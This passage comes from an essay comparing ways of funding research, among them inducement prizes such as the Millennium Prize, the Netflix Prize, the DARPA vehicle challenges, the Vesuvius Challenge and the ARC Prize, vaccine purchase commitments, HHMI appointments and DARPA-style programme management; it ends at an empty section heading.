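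Brunt and colleagues find no sign that inventors simply moved from other categories. They also find similar increases in patents among inventors who never entered a competition, and suggest that these inventors learned from the prize list where improvements were needed. Some inventors may still have delayed their patents to fit the schedule, or patented machines they would otherwise have kept secret.

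These results are limited evidence. The effect on patents appears only in the rotation years and is indistinguishable from zero over the whole century. The society announced just 16 gold medals in that time, and several of the medal estimates are no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for prize money. The comparison of medals with cash involves only small amounts of cash, so it is of little use for judging a prize large enough to pay for the research, which is what a team without other money would need.

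### What the reviews found, and how lists of prizes mislead

In their review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study, the agricultural one, that tried to establish whether prizes announced in advance cause more innovation. They trust the direction of its result but doubt that findings about Victorian farm machinery apply well to modern prizes. *The impact of innovation inducement prizes* (Gök, 2013) had already found that few evaluations assessed innovation at all, and those that did rarely assessed whether it would have happened without the prize. Gök thinks prizes can complement other funding under certain conditions but can't replace it. Williams suggests that government agencies run experiments to find out more.

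Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed six studies, which disagree about how much cash matters. They conclude that prestige usually matters more, and advise sponsors to spend on publicity before increasing the prize. They quote one expert's estimate that a $50,000 award can cost $500,000 a year to run properly. They also describe a study of about 10,000 software contests. People tried less hard when they had more competitors, as the models of limited entry predict, but larger groups of competitors did better on highly uncertain problems.

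Evidence for retroactive prizes is somewhat stronger. Kudymowa and colleagues put most weight on a study of 405 scientific prizes, which compared prizewinning topics with similar topics that hadn't won. Over the five to ten years after the award, the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers. But the committees may have been good at spotting topics that were about to grow, and more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

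With so few proper studies, people rely on famous examples such as the Longitude prize. These are a biased sample, because sponsors publicise their winners and unclaimed prizes tend to be forgotten. In 1852, for example, the agricultural society offered £1,000, twice its top prize for a steam cultivator, for a cheap substitute for Peruvian guano as fertiliser. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, nobody won it.

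AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) illustrates the bias toward prizes that were won. Its compilers spent 10 to 12 hours looking for prizes and describe the result as incomplete. Nearly every closed prize in their table went to a winner, and none is marked as having expired unclaimed. The table counts six X Prizes, one awarded and five still open, so it leaves out the Lunar X Prize, whose deadline had passed four years earlier without a winner. It also lists the Longitude prize as awarded to Harrison, with dates of 1714 to 1735, although in 1735 he had only just brought his first clock to London.

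Even a complete list would not show which winners would have succeeded without a prize. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) concludes from history that prizes are best at encouraging refinements. The agricultural competitions fit this conclusion fairly well, since the society often asked for the next improvement to an existing machine, but Harrison's watch fits it less well.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

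Completion prizes ought to suit mathematics better than any other field, because a sponsor can state the problem exactly and experts can check a proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. The offer had no deadline, so it could never count as a failure, but inflation has reduced its value. A million dollars in 2000 was worth about $1.7 million in 2022 money.

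The institute has awarded the prize for only one problem so far, the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent several years working through it and writing out the details. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, and he turned it down.

According to Infobae, the current rules require the solver to publish in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide standing, although the institute's board can approve others. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. After that, the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine it. The institute can split the prize, include someone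 whose earlier work was crucial, or pay nothing if it cannot settle who deserves the credit.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians and running on an unreleased model, found a case in which the flow does not stay smooth. This would settle the problem, because the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts an answer either way.

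OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, but Infobae's account shows how hard it would be to assign the credit anyway. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had spent a year on the problem, using AI models from both companies and working without an institutional budget. They had proved an important related result, building on years of work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster had told OpenAI about the work shortly before its announcement, and he accused the company of pressuring him and lacking transparency. OpenAI denied his account of the pressure and acknowledged that his and Alpöge's work came first. It said it had not looked at their data, but could not rule out that anonymised data derived from their use of its models had helped to train those models.

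On 20 November, Alpöge announced that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had been found and formally verified. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics.

These proofs have not all been checked to the same degree. Mathematicians have examined Perelman's for two decades and accept it. A computer has checked every step of the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a machine can verify. This makes a hidden error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the statement in the code matches the problem the institute posed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled, and in December the institute was still referring to "claims". A formal verification has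 also been announced for the Riemann Hypothesis, and the institute responded two weeks later. Under the two-year rule, it can't award a prize for either before late 2028.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the path from the Riemann announcement to "rigorous human understanding" as arduous. The institute acknowledges that the prize rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but defends their underlying principles, which concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. For most of the history of mathematics, a sponsor could treat correctness and understanding as one goal, because someone who had proved a theorem could usually explain it. Now the rules have to rely on a waiting period and a requirement of general acceptance to distinguish the two.

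The $1 million does not seem to have paid for any of this work. Perelman had started on his problem before the prize existed, and he refused the money. OpenAI gave up its claim in advance, and a company able to run 10,000 agents on an unreleased model did not need $1 million to cover its costs. Buckmaster and Alpöge would have benefited from funding at the start. Williams notes that academics can often work towards a prize only if a grant or an industry partner supports them in the meantime.

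The institute wanted the prizes to show the public that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, to encourage work on the hardest ones, and to honour historic achievements. It never claimed that the money would pay for the research. The prizes may have done well at the first aim. The sum appears in Quanta's headline, and a company that wants to show off a new model has good reason to choose a problem from a famous list. Nobody can say how much sooner the solutions came because of the prizes, since mathematicians would have wanted to prove the Riemann Hypothesis anyway.

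### Promising to buy a vaccine

In June 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis in young children.

A manufacturer that joined had to promise ten years of supply at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received a share of the fund in proportion to the amount it promised to supply, paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its first doses. The fund could cover this extra payment on about 430 million doses. Several firms could qualify, so a manufacturer that finished second could still be paid. Four made offers, but only GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer signed supply agreements at first.

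Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). They reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines and estimated that this had saved about 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This comparison is some evidence that the money sped up supply, although it covers only two vaccines and Kremer had helped develop the idea of the commitment.

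It is unclear whether the scheme sped up research, because the first two vaccines were already at a late stage of development in 2009. Kudymowa and colleagues conclude that the scheme increased the supply of an existing product and that nobody has yet tested a purchase commitment as a way of encouraging research. If the scheme did encourage research, the most likely example is a cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India, which joined in 2020. That vaccine also had grant support during development, so the effects of the two kinds of funding are hard to separate.

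Critics also object to the cost. Kudymowa and colleagues cite an estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which is poor value compared with other vaccine programmes. Others complain of supply shortages and too little competition among manufacturers. If the companies would have supplied the vaccine for less, part of the $1.5 billion was extra profit.

A commitment for a vaccine that does not yet exist would probably have to be more generous. Williams describes how Ernst Berndt and colleagues based the size of a malaria vaccine commitment on the revenues of recently launched commercial drugs, so that developers would have about as much to gain as they do from diseases of rich countries. Developers would also have to trust the sponsor to pay ten or fifteen years later, which is much more trust than manufacturers needed in 2009 when they had a vaccine almost ready.

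## Prizes paid in steps

Interim payments kept Harrison at work for decades, but the Board of Longitude negotiated them with him as it went along. The sponsor of a staged prize announces such payments in advance, and any team can earn them.

Suppose a project has two parts. The first costs $200,000 and has a 25% chance of success. The second costs $800,000 and has a 20% chance, so the whole project has a 5% chance. A lone team that is indifferent to risk would need an $8M prize for completing both parts to break even, and it might have to spend $1M of its own money before being paid. The sponsor could instead offer $800,000 for the first part and $4M for the second. The expected payout is $400,000 either way, but the team now risks only $200,000, because the first payment covers the cost of the second part.

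The sponsor has taken over the rest of the risk. One time in five, it will pay $800,000 and get half a solution. It also has to keep the final prize large enough for teams to continue after the first step. A 20% chance of $4M only just covers the cost of continuing, so if the sponsor moved any more money to the first step, a team that cared only about money would collect that payment and stop.

Paying for a step also shows rival teams that the problem may not be a dead end, which helps keep them from giving up, and that the sponsor keeps its word. If the sponsor requires winners to publish, everyone can start the next step from the best result so far. But someone has to choose the steps before anyone knows how to reach the goal. Teams will aim at whatever earns the money, so a badly chosen step can draw them away from the goal.

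### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. It released about 100 million past ratings and held others back for testing. It measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, roughly the typical gap in stars between the predicted and real ratings, with large misses counting for more. Cinematch had an error of 0.9525 on the test ratings, so the winner needed 0.8572 or lower. Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gave an error of about 1.05, only about 0.2 above the target.

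Jsoftware (2006) reproduces the Netflix contest's rules, which kept it open for at least five years. Until somebody reached a 10% improvement, Netflix would also pay $50,000 a year for the best result so far. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize* (2010), that result had to reduce the previous winner's error by at least 1%. The team also had to give Netflix its code and a description of the method, and license the method to the company. Netflix ranked teams publicly on one half of the hidden ratings and chose the winner on the other half, so a team could not win just by tuning its program to the leaderboard.

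Contestants matched Cinematch within a week and were halfway to the target within a month. By the first anniversary, three researchers at AT&T Labs had reached 8.43%. They won the $50,000 and, as Slashdot's *Close but no Cigar for Netflix Recommender System* notes, had to make their solution public. An enlarged team won another $50,000 in 2008 for reaching 9.44%. The last point and a half after the first anniversary took nearly two years, and the leading teams covered it largely by merging. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* describes both finalists as coalitions of teams that had to join forces to stay in the race.

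BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and The Ensemble finished with the same error on the test ratings, 0.8567, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier. Netflix said that its judges needed several weeks to validate the result, even though the test was a single number. The winning team's seven members had never all met in person before the award. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reports that more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries entered. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, had tried the problem early on. He spent the evenings of a ski holiday writing models but made no progress.

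Netflix never put the full winning method into use. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained why in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 Stars* (2012). The AT&T team's 2007 entry combined 107 algorithms, and Netflix found that blending two of them gave an error of about 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch. It rebuilt those two to handle billions of ratings and was still using them in 2012. The final entry combined hundreds of models, and the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then customers were also streaming films, so Netflix could learn from what they watched and depended less on star ratings.

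Netflix's first progress prize, for $50,000, produced the most useful result. If Netflix had offered only the $1 million prize, the AT&T team would have had good reason to keep its methods secret until 2009. The 10% target kept thousands of people working for two more years on accuracy that Netflix turned out not to need, although other companies and researchers could use the published methods. Netflix announced a second contest but cancelled it in 2010, after researchers showed they could identify some customers in the supposedly anonymous ratings and a customer sued.

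### The DARPA vehicle challenges

Congress gave DARPA the power to offer prizes in 1999, as the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) recounts. Congress also wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 142-mile desert route fastest within a time limit. Fifteen vehicles qualified. The one that got farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after 7.4 miles, so DARPA did not award the prize.

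DARPA repeated the contest in October 2005 with a 132-mile route and a $2 million prize. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 finalists got further than the best vehicle had the year before. DARPA had paid nothing for partial progress in the first contest, but teams had learned where their vehicles failed, and the promise of another race gave them a reason to fix the faults.

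The 2007 contest moved to a mock town, where vehicles had to cover 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic laws among other moving cars. DARPA offered $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 for the first three places, and gave eleven teams up to $1 million each in advance. Six vehicles finished, with Carnegie Mellon first, Stanford second and Virginia Tech third.

All three winners had received advances. This is weak evidence that the advances helped, since DARPA had chosen teams that it already thought strong, and two of the other teams finished without advances. But the more ambitious step would have shut out teams that couldn't pay for a second or third vehicle. At the National Academies workshop, the economist Philip Brookins raised a related worry, that people who lose after investing heavily may not enter again. He suggested reimbursing more participants so that later contests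 still have enough entrants.

These contests worked much like a single staged prize, although DARPA had not planned them that way, and the agency could choose each step after seeing the result of the last. A sponsor that announces every step at the start gives up this flexibility but can promise the later money, which DARPA's teams had to trust would come.

The army did not meet its 2015 target. In 2009 Google started a driverless car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. The project hired people from several of the other teams, including Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon, and later became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. The contests clearly helped to find and train these people, but it is harder to say how much they sped up the technology, because DARPA had been funding research on autonomous vehicles since the 1980s, some of it at Carnegie Mellon.

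### The Vesuvius Challenge

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that crumble when unrolled. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, spent some twenty years learning to unroll such scrolls virtually from X-ray scans. The remaining difficulty was the ink, which is also made of carbon and hardly shows up in the scans. In March 2023 he and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, published scans and offered $700,000 to the first team to read four passages of at least 140 characters each by the end of the year. Scholars had to be able to make out at least 85% of the characters in each passage.

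The organisers expected a large prize alone to make teams secretive, since a leading team would lose its advantage by sharing its methods. So they also gave out smaller prizes every month or two, many of them for a few thousand dollars, and required the winners to publish their code or data. These prizes were large enough to make publishing worthwhile for a student, and the other teams could then use what the winners had published.

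Casey Handmer, a physicist, spent hours looking at the scans and noticed a faint texture like cracked mud where there was ink. He published the finding and received $10,000. Luke Farritor, an undergraduate, then trained a model to detect the texture and in October 2023 found the Greek word for purple, which won him $40,000. Youssef Nader, a doctoral student, had found the same word by a different method and received $10,000. Farritor and Nader then joined Julian Schilliger, who had won several of the smaller prizes for software that traced the papyrus surface. The three won the grand prize with more than 2,000 characters, about 5% of one scroll.

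The organisers also used push funding. They hired people to trace the layers of papyrus by hand and gave the results to all the teams. This work was slow, and no contestant had much reason to do it for everyone else. Seales's earlier research had also relied on grants. The prizes achieved a great deal in ten months partly because he had already turned an archaeological puzzle into one that a student with a good graphics card could work on.

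It helped that the steps were easy to check and close to the goal. A model that finds ten letters has already recovered a little of the scroll's text, whereas a vehicle that can cross seven miles of desert may need a new design to cross a hundred. The next target, reading 90% of each of four scrolls in 2024, was a larger step, and no team reached it that year. In 2025 the organisers paid $60,000 to two researchers who found the title of another scroll.

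Collaboration between entrants may be a benefit in itself. At the National Academies workshop, Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon described a contest that invited losing entrants to advise the finalists. Of those invited, 85% were interested and over 40% worked with a finalist's team.

### The ARC Prize

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle sets that François Chollet, an AI researcher, began in 2019. In the first two sets, a program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable. Chollet wanted them to measure how well a system learns something it has not prepared for, so every puzzle follows a different rule and the puzzles that count towards the score are secret.

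He and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize in 2024. It offered $600,000 for a score of 85% on the first set, with smaller guaranteed prizes for the best scores and papers. Entrants had to publish their code to be eligible. The team with the highest score that year, 55.5%, chose to keep its method private rather than publish it for the prize on offer, so first place went to a team with 53.5%.

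The 2025 contest used a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and the grand prize for scoring 85% again went unclaimed. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered and that the best, which built on the 2024 winner's published method, scored 24% and received $25,000. The top paper prize was worth twice as much and went to a paper on a very small neural network that scored only 8%. Paying more for the paper than for the score is one way to stop entrants from chasing points with methods from which nobody learns anything, but it relies on judges' opinions about which ideas matter.

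Meanwhile, commercial models outscored the contest's entries. Chollet and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, a program built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per puzzle, compared with $0.20 for the winning entry. In 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scored above 90%. Neither system could enter the contest, because ARC Prize runs entries on limited hardware without internet access and requires contestants to release their own code and use only third-party code that the public may share.

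ARC Prize (2026) responded by guaranteeing the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize in its 2026 contest to the best open solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $425,000 for first place, subject to conditions on openness and the type of solution, and a $200,000 bonus for reaching 85%. The grand prize used to require completion but now depends mostly on rank, so somebody can win it with a score far below 85%. The contest runs until 2 November 2026, with results on 4 December. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that they combined their own program with the published 2025 winner and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which may not be the highest score.

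The newest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. Commercial models scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a score of 100%, which carries over to the next contest if nobody wins, and two milestone prizes of $37,500 during the year. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model had scored 99.9% with software that lets it reuse its earlier reasoning, in a run that cost about $19,000. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. Even a perfect score would not have won the $700,000, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers and the company does not publish it.

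The prize still has a purpose if its sponsors want methods that are cheap to run and open for anyone to study. The contest limits make sense for that goal, and no one has yet won under them. If the sponsors just want a machine that can solve the puzzles, a company has nearly built one without their $700,000. Chollet and colleagues argued in January that closing the accuracy gap on the first two sets was now mostly engineering, while closing the efficiency gap still needed new ideas. On that view, an 85% target tests engineering more than new ideas unless the limits on computing power are tight.

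The limits can't make entrants invent something new either. ARC Prize reports that all three winners of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone used open models released by large companies. The first-placed team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images, and said that hand-built tools made the results worse. The third-placed entrant had written a lot of extra machinery and got his best score with all of it switched off. The prize got these useful findings published, but much of the progress seems to have come from companies that were not competing.

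### Milestone awards for carbon removal

XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which the Musk Foundation funded with $100 million, ran from 2021 to 2025. The finalists had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and show how they could eventually remove billions of tonnes. Teams needed equipment and staff to do this, so in 2022 the judges gave $1 million each to fifteen promising entrants.

Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland in India, won the $50 million grand prize without having received one of the fifteen milestone awards. NetZero, which makes charcoal from crop waste, had received one and came second. The milestone money may have kept some good teams going, but the judges missed the eventual winner, which had to find other money to reach the final. It could still compete because the organisers left the contest open to teams without a milestone award.

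### Experiments and data on contest design

These cases differ in too many ways to show which rule affected the outcome. Better evidence comes mostly from online platforms, which run thousands of similar contests and can change one rule at a time.

The study of software contests that Kudymowa and colleagues describe is *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), by Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani. It covers 9,661 contests on the platform TopCoder, each of which lasted little more than an hour and had roughly ten to twenty contestants. The average contestant did worse when there were more rivals, but a larger group was more likely to include someone with an exceptionally good answer. This benefit mattered more for problems that drew on several areas of knowledge, where nobody could tell in advance which approach would work. The models that recommend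 only two contestants leave this effect out.

Competition can also change what people try. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Daniel Gross (2020) studied online logo design contests in which designers could submit several versions and the client rated them as they came in. He used image-comparison software to measure how much each new design differed from the designer's earlier ones. Designers with a top rating and no close rival tended to make small changes to the successful design. Designers were more likely to try something new when they had one strong rival, but many stopped submitting when they had several. A sponsor seeking original work would therefore want each leading team to face some serious competition, but not much.

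A public leaderboard shows contestants how much competition they have, which could encourage those who are close behind and discourage everyone else. Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall examined both effects in *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021). They used data from Kaggle, which hosts the ARC Prize, and ran an experiment in which only some student contestants could see the leaderboard. On average, the leaderboard improved the final results. This is consistent with the theory that secrecy can keep people working, because that theory concerns problems that may be impossible to solve. On Kaggle, somebody always has a score, and contestants who see it rise know that improvement is possible.

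A leaderboard shows contestants' scores but not their methods. Boudreau and Lakhani's *'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015) tested what happens when methods are shared too, using a two-week computational biology contest. Some contestants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while others had to wait until the end. Sharing early reduced participation and effort, but led to better solutions because people could build on the best ones. It also narrowed the search, since contestants gathered around approaches that already worked. This narrowing is the main risk in the Vesuvius design. It did no harm there because the published approach was good, but researchers who all build on an early mistake may take longer to notice it.

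*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2021), by Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons, reports on a contest run with a large life sciences company. Some entrants competed for a single prize, and others for the same total divided among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, especially from teams. This counts against spreading money over many winners, but less clearly against paying in steps, because a sponsor can still give each step a single winner. The losers risked little more than their time, so the experiment doesn't show how prize structure affects research teams that would run out of money.

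Outsiders do surprisingly well in some contests. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the platform InnoCentive, usually after failing to solve them internally. People were more likely to submit a winning solution when they judged the problem to be further from their own field. Women, who were often outside the main scientific networks, also did better than men. Both results cover only people who chose to submit, and outsiders probably submit only when they have an unusually promising idea, so a randomly chosen outsider wouldn't necessarily beat a specialist.

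In an earlier survey of the same platform, winning solvers reported working about 74 hours on average, and nearly three-quarters said they had based their solution at least partly on one they already had. InnoCentive was thus good at finding existing knowledge in unexpected places, which is different from getting people to spend years producing new knowledge.

The tasks in all these studies took between an hour and a few months. The finding that rivals reduce effort probably carries over to long research, where the effect may be larger because a team that expects to lose risks wasting years rather than an evening. The case for leaderboards looks less secure, because it depends on a score that a computer can calculate within minutes and that tracks what the sponsor wants. In research that takes years, a team may have nothing to score for most of that time, and a sponsor that insists on frequent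 scores will favour projects that can produce them.

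## Large bets on one team or programme

A funder making a large bet pays one team, usually for long enough to finish the work, including years when there may be no results to evaluate.

Some research achieves nothing below a certain size. A half-built particle accelerator can't run experiments, and a laboratory funded by two-year grants can't offer a good software engineer much of a career. Studies of grant size mostly find diminishing returns in ordinary laboratories, so this argument for large bets applies only where such a threshold exists.

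The parts of a project may also have to work together. Suppose an instrument has ten components, each built by a different laboratory with a 90% chance of making it work. The instrument then has only a 35% chance of working, even if the components fit together. A single team that can move its engineers to whichever component is having problems might raise each component's chance to 95%, and the instrument's to 60%.

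Secure funding may also make people more willing to take risks, because an early failure need not cost them their jobs.

### Paying people who fail early

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker, here a scientist, who succeeds or fails in each of two periods. The scientist can use a conventional method with a known chance of success (what economists call exploitation), try a new method whose chance of success nobody knows (exploration), or shirk. The funder sees only the results.

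Suppose a scientist has two periods to work in and a conventional method that succeeds 60% of the time. There is a 45% chance that a new method always works and a 55% chance that it never does. Using the conventional method in both periods produces 1.2 successes on average. Trying the new method first, and going back to the conventional one if it fails, produces an average of 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23 successes. The new method is therefore worth trying even though it will probably fail.

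Now suppose the scientist earns a bonus for each success, but the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period. A scientist who cares about the bonuses will use the conventional method, which earns 0.96 bonuses on average, compared with 0.9 for trying the new one.

The funder has a harder problem if the new method also takes more effort. Say a period of conventional work costs the scientist the equivalent of $10,000, a period with the new method costs $20,000, and a scientist who shirks always fails. Manso's formulas then give the cheapest set of payments that will persuade the scientist to explore:

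| First period | Second period | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | $94,400 |
| Failure | Success | $46,700 |
| Failure | Failure | $30,000 |
| Success | Failure | $0 |

A scientist who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, because rewarding early success would encourage the scientist to use the conventional method, which is more likely to produce it. In the first period, 55% of explorers fail, compared with 40% of people using the conventional method, so early failure is some evidence of exploration.

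Paying for failure also makes shirking more attractive, so the funder has to offer a large reward for two successes. It could instead drop the payment for early failure and increase the reward for two successes, but its expected cost would rise from $64,500 to $70,500. When the new method is less risky, the best contract pays nothing for failure and still doesn't reward early success.

Few research funders would pay a bonus for failing. The practical equivalent is to keep funding people after a bad start, and funders have to promise this in advance. With the numbers above, no series of one-period contracts would work, because rewarding early success would encourage researchers to use the conventional method, and rewarding early failure would encourage them to shirk.

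In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages both shirking and exploration, so whether it helps depends on whether preventing shirking matters more than encouraging exploration. The scientist in the model also stops using the new method once it fails, so a funder can be patient with a person without continuing to pay for an idea that hasn't worked.

Manso cites a laboratory experiment he helped run, in which paying people without penalising early failure, and rewarding later success, encouraged innovation. The experiment was too short to show whether the same terms matter over a scientific career.

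### The Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studies the careers of American biologists funded from two sources. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, appointed scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. Its first review was fairly lenient, and if it decided not to renew an appointment, it phased out the money over two years. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, paid for a particular project over a shorter period, and the money stopped if the scientist failed to renew the grant.

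HHMI chooses people who are already doing very well, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would reveal little about the effect of its funding terms. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to award winners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI investigators, a method called propensity-score weighting. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference in ability.

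The appointment increased the number of papers the investigators published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the same investigator's least-cited work from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues found that the investigators' research changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of inquiry.

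The main doubt is whether HHMI chose scientists who would have pulled ahead anyway. Its reviewers could consider unpublished results and colleagues' opinions of a candidate, which don't show up in publication records, and may have used them to spot scientists on the verge of a breakthrough. Azoulay and colleagues reply that rising stars should not have more flops, and the HHMI scientists did. But flops rose by 35% while total output rose by 39%, so the proportion of flops hardly changed. The proportion of top papers rose by about two-fifths, which could mean either that the scientists took more risks or that HHMI chose well.

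The change in research topics is better evidence that the scientists were exploring. But HHMI also provided a lot of money, so the study can't separate the effect of patience from that of a larger budget. The study is still some of the best evidence for long, flexible funding, though only for people already near the top of their field. A funder that has fewer talented applicants, or is worse at choosing among them, might see a much smaller benefit.

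### Programme managers who can end projects

HHMI lets its scientists decide when to change direction. DARPA gives much of that power to a programme manager, who usually joins for a few years from a university, a company or another part of government. The manager designs a programme around a technical goal and chooses the research teams. As results come in, the manager can change a team's milestones, move money to another team or end a project.

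In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) identify this authority and an unusually flexible organisation as the core of the DARPA model. They think the model suits research with a practical mission, in areas where the technology is young and neither companies nor ordinary grants are developing it well. It would be a poor fit for curiosity-driven research, such as a mathematician choosing her own problems.

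DARPA's methods fit Manso's argument better than they first appear to, because a manager can try several risky approaches and end the ones that fail without giving up on the programme. Each team still has good reason to choose a safe method, since it may lose its money after a missed milestone. Much of the exploration therefore depends on the manager's willingness to choose teams with unusual ideas and to set milestones those teams could meet.

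In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney analysed proposals to ARPA-E, an agency in the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA, to see how managers use this freedom. They found that managers did not simply follow reviewers' average scores and tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about. A proposal that every reviewer finds respectable can get the same average score as one that half of them love and half think is impossible. The managers' choices did not seem to reduce the projects' short-term output.

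*Know When to Fold 'Em* describes how managers regularly reviewed the selected projects and changed milestones, budgets and timetables during the work. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because managers don't intervene at random. They probably changed the plans of projects that were already in trouble and gave extra money to those that were doing well.

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy companies. The ARPA-E companies had a clear advantage in patents over every comparison group. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but no better than similar companies that had not applied. ARPA-E seems to have helped companies invent things without solving the problem of finding customers. This problem is easier for DARPA because the American armed forces may buy what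 it develops.

Famous successes, such as DARPA's part in creating the internet, are as biased a sample of large bets as they are of prizes. The ARPA-E studies are more useful, but they cover only one agency, and patents and company survival are easier to measure than breakthroughs.

### Teams that build one thing

A *focused research organisation* is a non-profit team that builds one tool or dataset for other scientists and then closes or hands over the work. It typically has a few dozen staff, tens of millions of dollars and about five years. Adam Marblestone, a scientist who helped develop the idea, co-founded Convergent Research in 2021 to set up such organisations.

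They aim to do work that suits neither universities nor companies. A doctoral student needs to publish papers and may get little credit for making a tool reliable enough for strangers to use. Investors have little reason to pay for a dataset that anyone can download. The Scientist describes a similar gap, the "valley of death" between a laboratory demonstration and a commercial product, which the US government wants to fill with its own programme.

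Two early examples are E11 Bio, which works on mapping the connections between brain cells, and Cultivarium, which works on tools for studying neglected microbes. The Lean Focused Research Organization, launched in 2023, develops Lean, the language in which a computer checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lean shows how valuable a shared tool can be, but its success is not clear evidence for this way of organising research. Before the organisation existed, Leonardo de Moura had started Lean at Microsoft, about ten years earlier, and mathematicians had built a large library of proofs in it.

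A narrow goal makes it easier to judge whether the team has delivered, and a planned end date means that closing doesn't have to be seen as failure. But a team that has spent three years building the wrong tool has little time or freedom to build another. The funder has to know at the start which tool the field is missing, while HHMI only has to decide which researchers to trust. There is no good comparison yet of these organisations with similar teams at universities, and most of them are too young for anyone to judge what difference their tools have made.

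### The genome and the brain

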